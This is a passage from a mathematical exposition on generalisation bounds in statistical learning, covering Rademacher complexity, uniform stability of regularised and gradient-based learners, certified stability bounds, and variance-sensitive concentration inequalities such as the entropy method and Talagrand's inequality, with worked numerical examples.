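The number $\mathrm{Rad}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity of the class (strictly, of its losses). It measures how well the losses of the best-matching predictor in the class can fit random noise. Bartlett and Mendelson's definition includes a factor of 2 and an absolute value, so the constants in their theorems differ from those here. Without the absolute value, a class with a single predictor has complexity zero and the bound reduces to Hoeffding's.

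For the birthday class, twice the complexity is about 0.80, because the class can match the loss to the random sign for any student who appears once in the sample. Only repeated draws of the same student limit the match. Adding the margin of 0.015 gives a bound of 0.82 on the gap, barely below the 0.83 from counting the mappings. No bound of this kind could do much better, because the class contains a mapping that is right about every sampled student and wrong about all the others, and its gap is about 0.61. The learner that guesses has a gap of about 0.30.

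The complexity is more useful for linear predictors. Suppose that the parameter vector $w$ and the inputs $x_i$ have length at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the supremum of $\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\,w\cdot x_i$ over $w$ is the length of $\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$. The signs are independent, so the mean squared length is at most $1/n$, and the complexity of the predictions is at most $1/\sqrt n$. Applying a loss that changes by at most one unit per unit of prediction does not increase the complexity, by a contraction inequality of Michel Ledoux and Michel Talagrand. For 10,000 observations and losses between 0 and 1, every such predictor therefore has a gap of at most $0.020+0.015=0.035$ with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of features.

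One can also estimate the complexity from the data. Averaging over the signs but not over the sample gives a function of the observations that again changes by at most $M/n$ when one observation changes, so McDiarmid's inequality also applies to it. Bartlett and Mendelson showed that a single draw of the signs is enough for the estimate. However, each draw requires an optimisation over the whole class, which they describe as hard for the classes of practical interest. They worked around this with rules for combining classes. For example, averaging the votes of any number of classifiers from a class does not raise its complexity.

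The idea of using random signs as a data-based penalty was a few years old by then. In *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning*, which dates from around 2000 despite the year on its online copy, Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2008) credit it to earlier work by Koltchinskii. They also point out that if some predictor in the class makes no errors, the true risk can fall much faster than $1/\sqrt n$, but the complexity of the whole class does not reflect this. They therefore restricted the supremum to predictors with small empirical risk, which requires a concentration inequality that uses the variance.

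Like a count of the predictors, $\Phi$ does not depend on how the algorithm searches its class. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018) gives an example with convex losses that are not functions of a linear prediction. Some methods that minimise the empirical risk there have a generalisation error $\sqrt d$ times that of stochastic gradient descent, where $d$ is the number of parameters. With 10,000 parameters the factor is 100. A bound that covers every minimiser of the empirical risk must be large enough to hold for these methods.

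### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff wanted a bound that does not depend on the class, since the class may be hard to describe and the algorithm may never explore most of it. The idea of using an algorithm's sensitivity instead goes back to the 1970s. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, trace it to a 1974 argument by Vapnik and Chervonenkis about the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible margin. Rogers, Wagner and Devroye followed with work on nearest-neighbour rules. In 1994, Gábor Lugosi and Mirosław Pawlak combined sensitivity with McDiarmid's inequality for particular classification rules.

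Let $A(S)$ be the predictor that an algorithm learns from the sample $S$. The algorithm has uniform stability $\gamma$ if

$$|\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S'),z)|\le\gamma$$

for every observation $z$ and every two samples $S$ and $S'$ of size $n$ that differ in one observation. Bousquet and Elisseeff defined stability by removing an observation instead of replacing it. Replacing is removing one and adding another, so doubling their constant gives a valid $\gamma$.

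The condition covers all samples and all test points, including very unlikely ones. For the least-squares learner, which predicts the sample mean, replacing one number changes the prediction by at most $1/n$ and the squared error by at most $2/n$, so $\gamma\le2/n$. The birthday learner has $\gamma=1$, because replacing the only observation of a student whose birthday is on an odd day makes the learner answer "even" for that student again, which raises the loss from 0 to 1. Yet replacing one observation never changes its gap by more than 0.0001. So uniform stability is sufficient for a small $c_k$ but not necessary. Kutin and Niyogi (2002) objected that several natural algorithms violate the condition, and studied weaker versions that tolerate large changes on rare samples.

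Uniform stability is useless for nearest-neighbour classification, because a new observation can land exactly on the test point and reverse the prediction. The method is still stable on average, since removing one of $n$ observations matters only if it was among the $k$ nearest, which has probability at most $k/n$. Bousquet and Elisseeff have a separate theorem for stability on average, but it rests on Chebyshev's inequality, so its margin has $\sqrt\delta$ in the denominator. For the single nearest neighbour, with $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the theorem gives a true error at most 0.19 above the leave-one-out error (the average error on each observation after training on the others). Bousquet and Elisseeff asked for uniform stability because they wanted an exponential bound.

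Classification raises another difficulty, because with the zero-one loss $\gamma$ is 0 for an algorithm that ignores its data and 1 for any other. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore considered classifiers that output a real number whose sign is the predicted label. Instead of the zero-one loss they used a ramp, which is 1 for a wrong sign and falls linearly to 0 as the output grows in the right direction. If replacing one training example changes the output by at most $a$ and the ramp has width $b$, the loss changes by at most $a/b$. The ramp is never below the zero-one loss, so a bound on the ramp loss also bounds the classification error.

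### Stability from strong convexity

Which algorithms are uniformly stable? The main family that Bousquet and Elisseeff identified minimises a convex training loss plus a penalty on large parameters,

$$F_S(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(w,Z_i)+\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2.$$

Assume that the loss is convex in $w$ and $L$-Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in $w$. The penalty makes $F_S$ strongly convex, so that moving away from its minimiser $w$ costs at least a quadratic amount: for every $v$,

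$$F_S(v)\ge F_S(w)+\frac\lambda2\|v-w\|^2.$$

Let $S'$ differ from $S$ in observation $i$, and let $w'$ be the minimiser of $F_{S'}$. Write the inequality for $F_S$ at the point $w'$ and for $F_{S'}$ at the point $w$, and add the two:

$$\lambda\|w-w'\|^2\le\big[F_S(w')-F_{S'}(w')\big]-\big[F_S(w)-F_{S'}(w)\big].$$

The objectives $F_S$ and $F_{S'}$ share the penalty and $n-1$ losses. Only the losses on $Z_i$ and on its replacement $Z_i'$ are left on the right-hand side, which becomes

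$$\frac1n\Big(\big[\ell(w',Z_i)-\ell(w,Z_i)\big]+\big[\ell(w,Z_i')-\ell(w',Z_i')\big]\Big)\le\frac{2L}n\|w-w'\|.$$

Dividing by $\|w-w'\|$ shows that the parameters move by at most $2L/(\lambda n)$, and by the Lipschitz property no loss moves by more than

$$\gamma\le\frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}.$$

The bound does not depend on the dimension of $w$. The argument also works if $w$ must stay in a convex set, such as a ball. For a support vector machine, $L$ is at most the largest length of an input, and the result holds if the machine has no constant offset. Practitioners usually include one, and Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether their analysis extends to it. They proved a similar bound, proportional to $M^2/(\lambda n)$, for the Gibbs algorithm, which chooses a probability distribution over predictors subject to a penalty of $\lambda$ times the distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from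 a fixed reference distribution.

Without a penalty the derivation breaks down, since a convex loss may be flat around its minimum and a tiny change in the data can then send the minimiser far away. Bousquet and Elisseeff concluded that their method does not suit algorithms that simply minimise the empirical risk. A stable algorithm has to depart from the minimiser and accept some training errors. (Least squares on a single mean escapes because the squared loss is itself strongly convex.)

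### The bound of 2002

Uniform stability bounds both the mean of the gap and its sensitivity. To bound the mean, let $Z_i'$ be a new independent observation, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the sample with $Z_i'$ in place of $Z_i$. The mean true risk is $E[\ell(A(S),Z_i')]$, because $Z_i'$ is independent of $S$. The mean training loss on observation $i$ is $E[\ell(A(S),Z_i)]$, which equals $E[\ell(A(S^{(i)}),Z_i')]$ by swapping $Z_i$ and $Z_i'$. Since $S$ and $S^{(i)}$ differ in one observation, stability implies that the mean true risk exceeds this mean training loss by at most $\gamma$. Averaging over $i$ shows that the mean gap is also at most $\gamma$.

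For the sensitivity, replace one observation. The true risk is a mean of losses that each move by at most $\gamma$, so it moves by at most $\gamma$. In the empirical risk, the $n-1$ unchanged observations contribute at most another $\gamma$. The replaced one contributes at most $M/n$, because the old and the new loss belong to different observations and can be anywhere between 0 and $M$. Hence $c_k\le2\gamma+M/n$, and McDiarmid's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

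$$R(A(S))-\hat R(A(S))\le\gamma+(2n\gamma+M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound, restated for replacing one observation. With 10,000 observations, $\delta=0.01$ and $M=1$, the bound is 0.046 for $\gamma=1/n$, three times the margin for a fixed predictor. For $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$ it is about 3, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1.

The larger value of $\gamma$ matters in practice. Suppose the loss has $L=1$ and values between 0 and 1, and $w$ stays in a ball of radius 1, so the penalty is at most $\lambda/2$. The mean excess risk, meaning the true risk of the learned predictor minus that of the best $w$ in the ball, is then at most $\lambda/2+\gamma$. The first term comes from the penalty and the second from the mean gap.

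| $\lambda$ | Largest penalty, $\lambda/2$ | $\gamma=2/(\lambda n)$ | Bound on the mean excess risk | Bound of 2002 on the gap, $\delta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.046 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 3.1 |

The mean excess risk is smallest at $\lambda=2/\sqrt n=0.02$, where $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$. This penalty gives the best guarantee on average but no high-probability guarantee. At $\lambda=2$ the guarantee on the gap is good, but the penalty is so heavy that the learned $w$ cannot have length above 1/2. Bousquet and Elisseeff noted that their result is non-trivial only if $\lambda$ is much larger than $1/\sqrt n$, and that theory does not rule out the best $\lambda$ shrinking faster than that. They thought a bound of order $1/\sqrt{\lambda n}$ was reasonable and left it as an open problem.

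For linear predictors, the Rademacher bound is better than the stability bound. In the setting of the table, it is 0.035 for every $\lambda$. Stability is more useful when the class is too rich for a uniform bound, as in Feldman and Vondrák's convex problems, or when nobody can describe the class.

### Where the factor of √n comes from

The bound on the mean gap is $\gamma$, while the high-probability bound contains $2\gamma\sqrt{n\ln(1/\delta)/2}$, which is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt n$. This factor comes from McDiarmid's inequality, which combines the constants as $\sqrt{\sum_kc_k^2}=\sqrt n\,(2\gamma+M/n)$ and so covers the case where all $n$ observations have their worst possible effect in the same sample.

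The 2002 bound can be far larger than the actual gap between expected and training loss, even for a learner with a single parameter. Let the observations be coin tosses $Z_i=\pm1$ with mean $\mu$, let $w$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, and let the loss be $(1-wZ)/2$, which lies between 0 and 1. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\lambda=0.005$, the learner picks $w=100\bar Z$, cut off at $\pm1$, where $\bar Z$ is the sample mean. Its stability is exactly $\gamma=0.01$, because replacing a $-1$ by a $+1$ can move $w$ by 0.02 and the loss by 0.01. The 2002 bound on the gap is then 3.1. If the coin is fair, the gap is below 0.013 with 99% probability.

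The gap of this learner is $w(\bar Z-\mu)/2$. Replacing one sample point changes the gap by at most $0.01\,|\bar Z-\mu|$ through $w$, plus 0.0001 through $\bar Z$. The first term is near 0.01 only if the sample mean is close to 0 while the true mean is close to 1, as if a coin that almost always lands on one side had landed on the other in about half of 10,000 tosses. In an ordinary sample $|\bar Z-\mu|$ is about 0.01, so the change is at most about 0.0002. The bound used in the proof is 0.0201, which is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt n = 100$.

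More generally, replacing an observation changes the loss at each point $z$ by some amount between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. The true risk changes by the expected value of these amounts, and the empirical risk by their average over the sample. In most samples these two changes nearly cancel, so one would expect their difference to be of order $\gamma/\sqrt n$. The constant $2\gamma$ covers the worst case, where the two changes have opposite signs and size $\gamma$. Work from 2018 onwards used the cancellation in typical samples to remove the factor $\sqrt n$, at first only in part.

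### How one obtains stability constants today

Analysis by hand remains the main source. It covers regularised learning, and it also covers gradient descent on smooth convex losses, which Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer treated in 2016. If the steps are not too long, a gradient step on such a loss never moves two parameter vectors further apart. Two runs whose samples differ in one observation can therefore separate only through that observation, by at most $2L\alpha_t/n$ in a step of length $\alpha_t$. Over the whole run,

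$$\gamma\le\frac{2L^2}n\sum_t\alpha_t.$$

With $L=1$ and 1,000 steps of length 0.01 on 10,000 observations, $\gamma$ is 0.002 and the 2002 bound on the gap is 0.62. Every further step increases $\gamma$. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026) say in *Algorithmic Stability I* that the extra factor $\sqrt n$ is most harmful for such iterative algorithms.

An algorithm that is too complicated to analyse can be made stable by bagging, which means training it on many random subsamples and averaging the predictions. Suppose each subsample has $m$ of the $n$ observations and predictions lie between 0 and 1. A given observation appears in a fraction $m/n$ of the subsamples, so replacing it moves the average over all subsamples by at most $m/n$. The drawback is a loss of statistical efficiency. With 10,000 observations, guaranteeing $\gamma=0.01$ for the absolute error in this way means that each predictor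 can be trained on only 100 of them.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, show that one mostly cannot measure stability by running the algorithm. They consider a weaker property than uniform stability: dropping one of $n$ observations rarely changes the prediction at a new point by more than a set tolerance. A test may run the algorithm on any data but may not look inside it, and it may certify an unstable algorithm at most, say, 5% of the time. If "rarely" means at most 10% of the time, the data are real numbers, and only $n$ labelled observations are available, then every valid test certifies even a perfectly stable algorithm with probability at most 5.6%. This limit rises with the number of labelled observations and reaches 100% only at about $28n$. A limit of the same form applies to the number of training runs.

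These results do not apply to a method that follows the training computation itself. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, October 2026) uses such a method, Abstract Gradient Training, which comes from the formal verification of neural networks. It trains the network with an interval in place of each parameter. At every step, the interval contains every value the parameter could have if someone had replaced up to $k$ of the $n$ training observations with anything else. Passing a test input through the network with these intervals as weights gives an interval for its loss, and the width of that interval is a certified limit on how much the loss can change. The method does not require convexity or a known Lipschitz constant.

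Such a certificate describes the sample at hand, and other samples could be less stable. To deal with this, let $\gamma(S)$ be the stability at sample $S$, and let $d(S,S^*)$ be the number of observations in which two samples differ. For a chosen $b>0$, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker define a smoothed version,

$$B(S)=\sup_{S^*}\gamma(S^*)\,e^{-b\,d(S,S^*)},$$

which discounts the instability of a sample according to its distance from $S$. Replacing one observation changes $\ln B$ by at most $b$, so $\ln B$ satisfies the bounded-difference condition, and McDiarmid's inequality applies to the stability constant itself. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the observed sample,

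$$E\big[R(A(S))-\hat R(A(S))\big]\le B(S_{\mathrm{obs}})\,\exp\left(b\sqrt{\frac n2\ln\frac1\delta}+\frac{nb^2}8\right).$$

For $b=1/\sqrt n$ and $\delta=0.01$, the exponential factor is 5.2 for every $n$, so the size of the bound depends on how quickly the certified stability worsens as observations in the sample are replaced. If the certified stability is at most $C/n$ for every sample, the bound is $0.0005\,C$ at $n=10{,}000$. If it grows linearly with the number $k$ of replaced observations, as $C(k+1)/n$, the bound at the same $n$ is $0.019\,C$ and shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$.

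In experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker certified small classifiers, mostly with one hidden layer of 16 units. The inputs were a synthetic two-dimensional data set, images of handwritten digits, or features from larger frozen networks, including three language models. Most training sets had 500 observations. They report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than earlier guaranteed bounds, and competitive with numerical estimates that carry no guarantee. One of these estimates repeatedly fell below the true gap. Certifying 100 values of $k$ took two to four seconds. The bounds loosen in deeper networks because the intervals widen with every layer, and long training can make the bounds vacuous.

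The theorem bounds the mean gap over all samples, not the gap of a particular trained predictor. To bound the latter, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker insert certified constants into the 2002 bound, and they call the result considerably looser. Their constant, $\hat\gamma$, limits the change in the loss when all $n$ observations change at once, and the bound multiplies it by $1+\sqrt{2n\ln(1/\delta)}$, which is 56 for 500 observations and $\delta=0.05$. Because $\hat\gamma$ already covers a change in every observation, McDiarmid's inequality is unnecessary. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap of the predictor that the algorithm would learn from an arbitrary data set fixed in advance. The loss of the predictor learned from the actual sample differs from the fixed predictor's loss by at most $\hat\gamma$ at every point. The two gaps therefore differ by at most $2\hat\gamma$, which reduces the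 factor from 56 to 2.

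## Replacing the range by the variance, 1996 to 2012

McDiarmid's inequality measures the influence of an observation by the largest change it can cause, however rare that change is. Suppose an inspector examines 10,000 products, of which one in a hundred is defective, and counts the different kinds of defect. Like the number of distinct values in a sample, this count changes by at most one when one product changes, so McDiarmid's margin at $\delta=0.01$ is again 152. But only about 100 products are defective, so replacing a product usually swaps one sound item for another and leaves the count unchanged.

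The variance reflects how rare the changes are. Fix all products but one and redraw that one. The count rises by one only if the new product has a defect that no other product has. The probability of this is at most 0.01, so the conditional variance $\mathrm{Var}_k(f)$ is at most 0.0099, whereas a variable with range 1 can have a variance of 0.25. Adding over the observations gives the sum of conditional variances, written from here on as

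$$\Sigma^2(f)(x)=\sum_{k=1}^n\mathrm{Var}_k(f)(x).$$

Here $x$ is the whole sample. For the defect count, $\Sigma^2(f)$ is at most 99 for every sample, while the bounded-difference condition alone allows 2,500. The Efron–Stein inequality therefore bounds the standard deviation of the count by 10 instead of 50, but an exponential tail bound with this variance needs a further argument.

### Bernstein's inequality for general functions

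McDiarmid gave such a bound in a survey of 1998. Let $E_k[f]$ be the mean of $f$ when one redraws only observation $k$, and suppose that $f$ never exceeds $E_k[f]$ by more than $b$, for any $k$. Then

$$P\big(f-E[f]\ge t\big)\le\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2V+2bt/3}\right),\qquad V=\sup_x\Sigma^2(f)(x).$$

For the average of $n$ independent terms with variance $v$ that never exceed their mean by more than $M$, the theorem reduces to Bernstein's inequality. Redrawing one term gives a conditional variance of $v/n^2$ whatever the other terms are, so $V=v/n$ and $b=M/n$. The proof gives a slightly sharper version, with margin $\sqrt{2V\ln(1/\delta)}+b\ln(1/\delta)/3$. For an average of terms with variance 0.01 and $M=1$, this is again 0.0032. For the defect count, with $V=99$ and $b=1$, it is 32 instead of 152.

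### The entropy method

McDiarmid proved his inequalities using martingales. In 1996, Michel Talagrand proved inequalities of this kind for the largest of many sums, by induction on the number of observations. Massart (2000), in *About the constants in Talagrand's concentration inequalities for empirical processes*, calls Talagrand's proof rather intricate and credits Michel Ledoux with a much simpler approach, which became known as the entropy method. Maurer (2012), in *Thermodynamics and concentration*, reduced the entropy method to a few elementary steps and derived both of McDiarmid's inequalities from them.

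The Chernoff method requires a bound on the logarithm of $E[e^{s(f-E[f])}]$, which splits into one term per observation only when $f$ is a sum. The entropy method replaces this logarithm with a related quantity that is bounded above by a sum of one term per observation, even when $f$ is not a sum.

**The tilted law.** Let $\mu$ be the joint distribution of the independent observations. The exponentially tilted law $\mu_s$ reweights every sample in proportion to $e^{sf}$:

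$$\frac{d\mu_s}{d\mu}=\frac{e^{sf}}{E[e^{sf}]}.$$

As $s$ grows, samples with a large $f$ become more likely. (In physics, this is the distribution of a system with energy $-f$ at temperature $1/s$.) Let $E_s$ be the mean under $\mu_s$. The entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the tilted law relative to the original one:

$$S(s)=D(\mu_s\|\mu)=s\,E_s[f]-\ln E[e^{sf}].$$

**The Herbst identity.** The derivative of $\ln E[e^{sf}]$ with respect to $s$ is $E_s[f]$, so

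$$\frac{d}{ds}\left(\frac1s\ln E[e^{sf}]\right)=\frac{E_s[f]}{s}-\frac{\ln E[e^{sf}]}{s^2}=\frac{S(s)}{s^2}.$$

The function in the bracket tends to $E[f]$ as $s$ goes to zero. Integrating from 0 to $s$ and multiplying by $s$ gives

$$\ln E\left[e^{s(f-E[f])}\right]=s\int_0^s\frac{S(u)}{u^2}\,du.$$

An upper bound on the entropy therefore gives a tail bound. For example, if $S(u)\le\sigma^2u^2/2$ for all positive $u$, the right-hand side is at most $\sigma^2s^2/2$, its value for a normal variable with variance $\sigma^2$.

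**Tensorisation.** Let $S_k(s)$ be the entropy when only observation $k$ is random and the others are fixed. Like the conditional variance, it may depend on the others. The tensorisation inequality is

$$S(s)\le E_s\Big[\sum_{k=1}^nS_k(s)\Big].$$

Its proof averages the observations out of the tilted density one at a time and uses the convexity of $x\ln x$. The two sides are equal for sums but can differ when observations interact. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the tilted law makes two fair coins always agree. Its entropy is $\ln2$, or 0.69. Fixing one coin determines the other, so each $S_k$ is also 0.69 and their sum is 1.39. Maurer notes that dividing the inequality by $s^2$ and letting $s$ go to zero gives the Efron–Stein inequality.

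**One observation at a time.** Differentiating the formula for the entropy shows that $S_k'(s)$ equals $s$ times the variance of $f$ under the tilted law of observation $k$ alone. Writing $\mathrm{Var}_{k,u}(f)$ for this variance at tilt $u$,

$$S_k(s)=\int_0^su\,\mathrm{Var}_{k,u}(f)\,du.$$

If changing observation $k$ alone changes $f$ by at most $c_k$, then the variance of $f$ over that observation is at most $c_k^2/4$ under every law, tilted or not. Hence $S_k(s)\le s^2c_k^2/8$, and the Herbst identity gives McDiarmid's inequality of 1989 with the correct factor 2 in the exponent.

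To use the original variance instead, one has to show that tilting does not increase it too much. The variance is at most the mean squared distance from any fixed number, here $E_k[f]$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}_{k,u}(f)\le\frac{E_k\left[(f-E_kf)^2e^{u(f-E_kf)}\right]}{E_k\left[e^{u(f-E_kf)}\right]}\le e^{bu}\,\mathrm{Var}_k(f).$$

The exponential in the numerator is at most $e^{bu}$, and the denominator is at least 1 by Jensen's inequality. Inserting this in the integral and adding over the observations gives

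$$S(s)\le\frac{bs\,e^{bs}-e^{bs}+1}{b^2}\;E_s\left[\Sigma^2(f)\right].$$

The tilted mean of $\Sigma^2(f)$ is at most its supremum $V$. With this replacement, the Herbst integral has a closed form:

$$\ln E\left[e^{s(f-E[f])}\right]\le\frac V{b^2}\left(e^{bs}-bs-1\right).$$

For small $s$ the right-hand side is close to $s^2V/2$, the value for a normal variable with variance $V$. The Chernoff method with $s=\ln(1+bt/V)/b$ then gives Bennett's inequality, which is slightly stronger than Bernstein's and implies McDiarmid's 1998 theorem.

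Other one-coordinate estimates suit other functions. Let $\inf_kf$ be the smallest value that $f$ can take when only observation $k$ changes. Maurer shows that

$$P\big(f-E[f]>t\big)\le\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2W}\right),\qquad W=\sup_x\sum_k\big(f-\inf\nolimits_kf\big)^2.$$

This counts only the changes that lower $f$. For the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix with independent entries between −1 and 1, the squares of these changes add up to at most 16, as in the Efron–Stein calculation, so the upper margin at $\delta=0.01$ is 12 for a matrix of any size. For a 100 by 100 matrix, McDiarmid's inequality of 1989 gives 216, even though no such matrix has an eigenvalue above 100.

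In *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (October 2026), Eshima, Esposito and Paudice avoid the Herbst identity by starting from the divergence in the opposite direction, $D(\mu\|\mu_s)$. This equals $\ln E[e^{s(f-E[f])}]$ exactly, so no integration is needed. They bound it by the supremum, over all samples, of the sum of the one-coordinate divergences. When the conditional variances are bounded, their tail bound is the same as one that Maurer proved in 2012 using the Herbst identity (stated there for the lower tail). Their argument also covers some functions with infinite variance.

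### Self-bounding functions

The step from $E_s[\Sigma^2(f)]$ to the supremum is wasteful when only a few unlikely samples have a large variance. One can avoid it if the function itself bounds its own variance. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (1999), in *A sharp concentration inequality with applications*, treat non-negative functions $f$ for which there are functions $f_k$ of the other $n-1$ observations with

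$$0\le f-f_k\le1\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{k=1}^n(f-f_k)\le f.$$

Such functions are now known as self-bounding. Usually $f_k$ is the value of $f$ after leaving out observation $k$. Since $f-f_k$ lies between 0 and 1, its square is no larger than itself, and the Efron–Stein inequality gives $\mathrm{Var}(f)\le E[f]$. In the entropy method, the tilted mean that needs a bound is then at most $E_s[f]$. This is the derivative of $\ln E[e^{sf}]$, so the entropy inequality becomes a differential inequality that one can solve without a supremum. The result is

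$$P(f\ge E[f]+t)\le\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2E[f]+2t/3}\right),\qquad P(f\le E[f]-t)\le\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2E[f]}\right).$$

An example from learning theory is $n$ times the empirical Rademacher complexity, for losses between 0 and 1:

$$f=E_\sigma\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell(h,Z_i).$$

Let $f_k$ be the same quantity without observation $k$. Adding a term with a random sign cannot lower the mean of the supremum, and it raises the supremum by at most 1. For given signs, let the predictor $h^*$ attain the supremum. Leaving out observation $k$ lowers the supremum by at most $\sigma_k\ell(h^*,Z_k)$, and these terms sum to the supremum. Averaging over the signs shows that $f$ is self-bounding. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2003) used this argument for norms of random vectors in *Concentration inequalities using the entropy method*.

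The linear predictors of the previous section have a complexity of at most 0.01 for 10,000 observations, so $E[f]\le100$. At 99% confidence, the lower-tail bound then gives a margin of 30 for $f$, so the true complexity is at most 0.003 above the value measured on the sample. McDiarmid's inequality gives a margin of 0.015.

The variance bound $E[f]$ improves on $n/4$ only if the mean is below a quarter of the number of observations. The number of distinct values among $n$ draws is also self-bounding, because removing a draw lowers the count only if that draw's value occurs once. With 100 equally likely values and 10,000 draws, the lower margin is 30, compared with 152 from McDiarmid's inequality. With 20,000 equally likely values and the same number of draws, the mean count is 7,870 and the lower margin is 269, which is worse than McDiarmid's.

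Another self-bounding quantity is the base-2 logarithm of $T$, the number of different ways in which a class of classifiers can label the observed inputs. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart deduced that the logarithm of the mean of $T$ is at most 1.44 times the mean of the logarithm. This settled a question of Vladimir Vapnik's about when empirical risk minimisation converges quickly, because the two quantities, divided by $n$, must either both tend to zero or both fail to. They also obtained a bound that a practitioner can compute from the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error of a classifier from the class exceeds its training error by at most

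$$\sqrt{\frac{6\ln T}{n}}+5\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

They offered it as an illustration and did not try to optimise it. At $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$ the second term alone is 0.115.

### The largest gap in a class

Talagrand's inequality of 1996 concerned suprema of sums, such as the largest gap $\Phi$ between true and empirical risk over a class of predictors. McDiarmid's inequality gives $\Phi$ the margin 0.0152 even if every predictor in the class has a loss with tiny variance. The sharpened form of Talagrand's inequality is in Bousquet (2002), *A Bennett concentration inequality and its application to suprema of empirical processes*. Let the observations be independent and identically distributed, let losses lie between 0 and 1, and let $\sigma^2$ be the largest variance of the loss of any predictor in the class. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

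$$\Phi\le E[\Phi]+\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\sigma^2+2E[\Phi]\big)\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

For a class with a single predictor, $E[\Phi]$ is zero and this is Bernstein's inequality.

A short calculation shows where the extra $2E[\Phi]$ comes from. Write $G=n\Phi$ as the supremum over $h$ of the sum of $g_h(Z_i)=R(h)-\ell(h,Z_i)$. Let $G_k$ be the supremum without observation $k$, let $h_k$ be the predictor that attains it, and let $Y_k=g_{h_k}(Z_k)$. Since $h_k$ is still available when observation $k$ returns, $G-G_k\ge Y_k$. Also, $G-G_k\le1$, and as for self-bounding functions the differences $G-G_k$ add up to at most $G$. Both $G-G_k$ and $Y_k$ are at most 1, so

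$$(G-G_k)^2\le Y_k^2+2(G-G_k-Y_k).$$

The predictor $h_k$ does not depend on $Z_k$, so $Y_k$ has mean zero and its mean square is at most $\sigma^2$. Summing over $k$, taking expectations and applying the Efron–Stein inequality gives $\mathrm{Var}(G)\le n\sigma^2+2E[G]$. The right-hand side is $n^2$ times the variance factor in the theorem. Bousquet uses the entropy method to derive the exponential bound from the same quantities.

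Talagrand had left these constants unspecified, and reaching them took several years. The factor on the variance in the exponent is 1 in Bernstein's inequality, 42 in Ledoux's and 8 in Massart's. Other things equal, a factor of 42 makes the variance term of the margin 6.5 times as wide. Massart asked whether the constants for a single function could hold for a supremum. Rio (2002), in *Une inégalité de Bennett pour les maxima de processus empiriques*, reached the exact variance constant, and Bousquet then improved the coefficient of the last term from 1/2 to 1/3. Klein and Rio later treated the lower tail.

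For the linear predictors of the previous section, $E[\Phi]$ is at most 0.020. If $\sigma^2$ has its largest possible value, 1/4, the margin around the mean is 0.0165, slightly worse than McDiarmid's. If every predictor in the class has a loss variance of at most 0.01, the margin is 0.0069, and the total bound on the gap falls from McDiarmid's 0.035 to 0.027. Most of that 0.027 is the mean, which the inequality does not reduce. A rich class also usually contains bad predictors whose losses vary a lot, so $\sigma^2$ is rarely small for the whole class.

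The remedy is to apply the inequality only to predictors near the best one. Local Rademacher complexities measure the richness of these low-variance subclasses. Applying Bousquet's inequality repeatedly to smaller and smaller subclasses, as in *Statistical learning with indirect observations* (2012), can show that the excess risk shrinks almost as fast as $1/n$ under favourable conditions.

Using the variance can also give a tighter bound on the fluctuations of the smallest training error in a class. Changing one observation moves this error by at most $1/n$, so McDiarmid's inequality gives only a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$. Boucheron and colleagues showed in 2003 that for a class with Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension $d$ and expected smallest error $m$, the typical fluctuation is of order $\sqrt{m/n}+d^{1/4}n^{-3/4}$. With $m=0.01$, $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, this is about 0.003 instead of 0.01,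 up to constants. They expected the result to help with model selection, which compares the smallest training errors of several classes after adding a penalty for the size of each.

### The worst configuration

In McDiarmid's theorem of 1998, $V$ is the largest value of $\Sigma^2(f)$ over all samples, including samples that never occur. For example, if $f=x_1\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the mean of the other observations, redrawing one of those observations has no effect when $x_1=0$ and as much effect as in an ordinary average when $x_1=1$. $V$ is calculated at the largest $|x_1|$, even if $x_1$ is almost always near zero.

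The same happens if one replaces $x_1$ by an average, which also keeps the influence of every single observation small. Suppose an engineer tests 5,000 units of one component and 5,000 of another, and each unit fails with probability 0.01. The share $A$ of failures in the first group times the share $B$ in the second estimates the probability that both components of a machine fail, which is 0.0001. Redrawing a test in the first group matters in proportion to $B$, and redrawing one in the second group matters in proportion to $A$:

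$$\Sigma^2(AB)=\frac{0.0099}{5000}\left(A^2+B^2\right).$$

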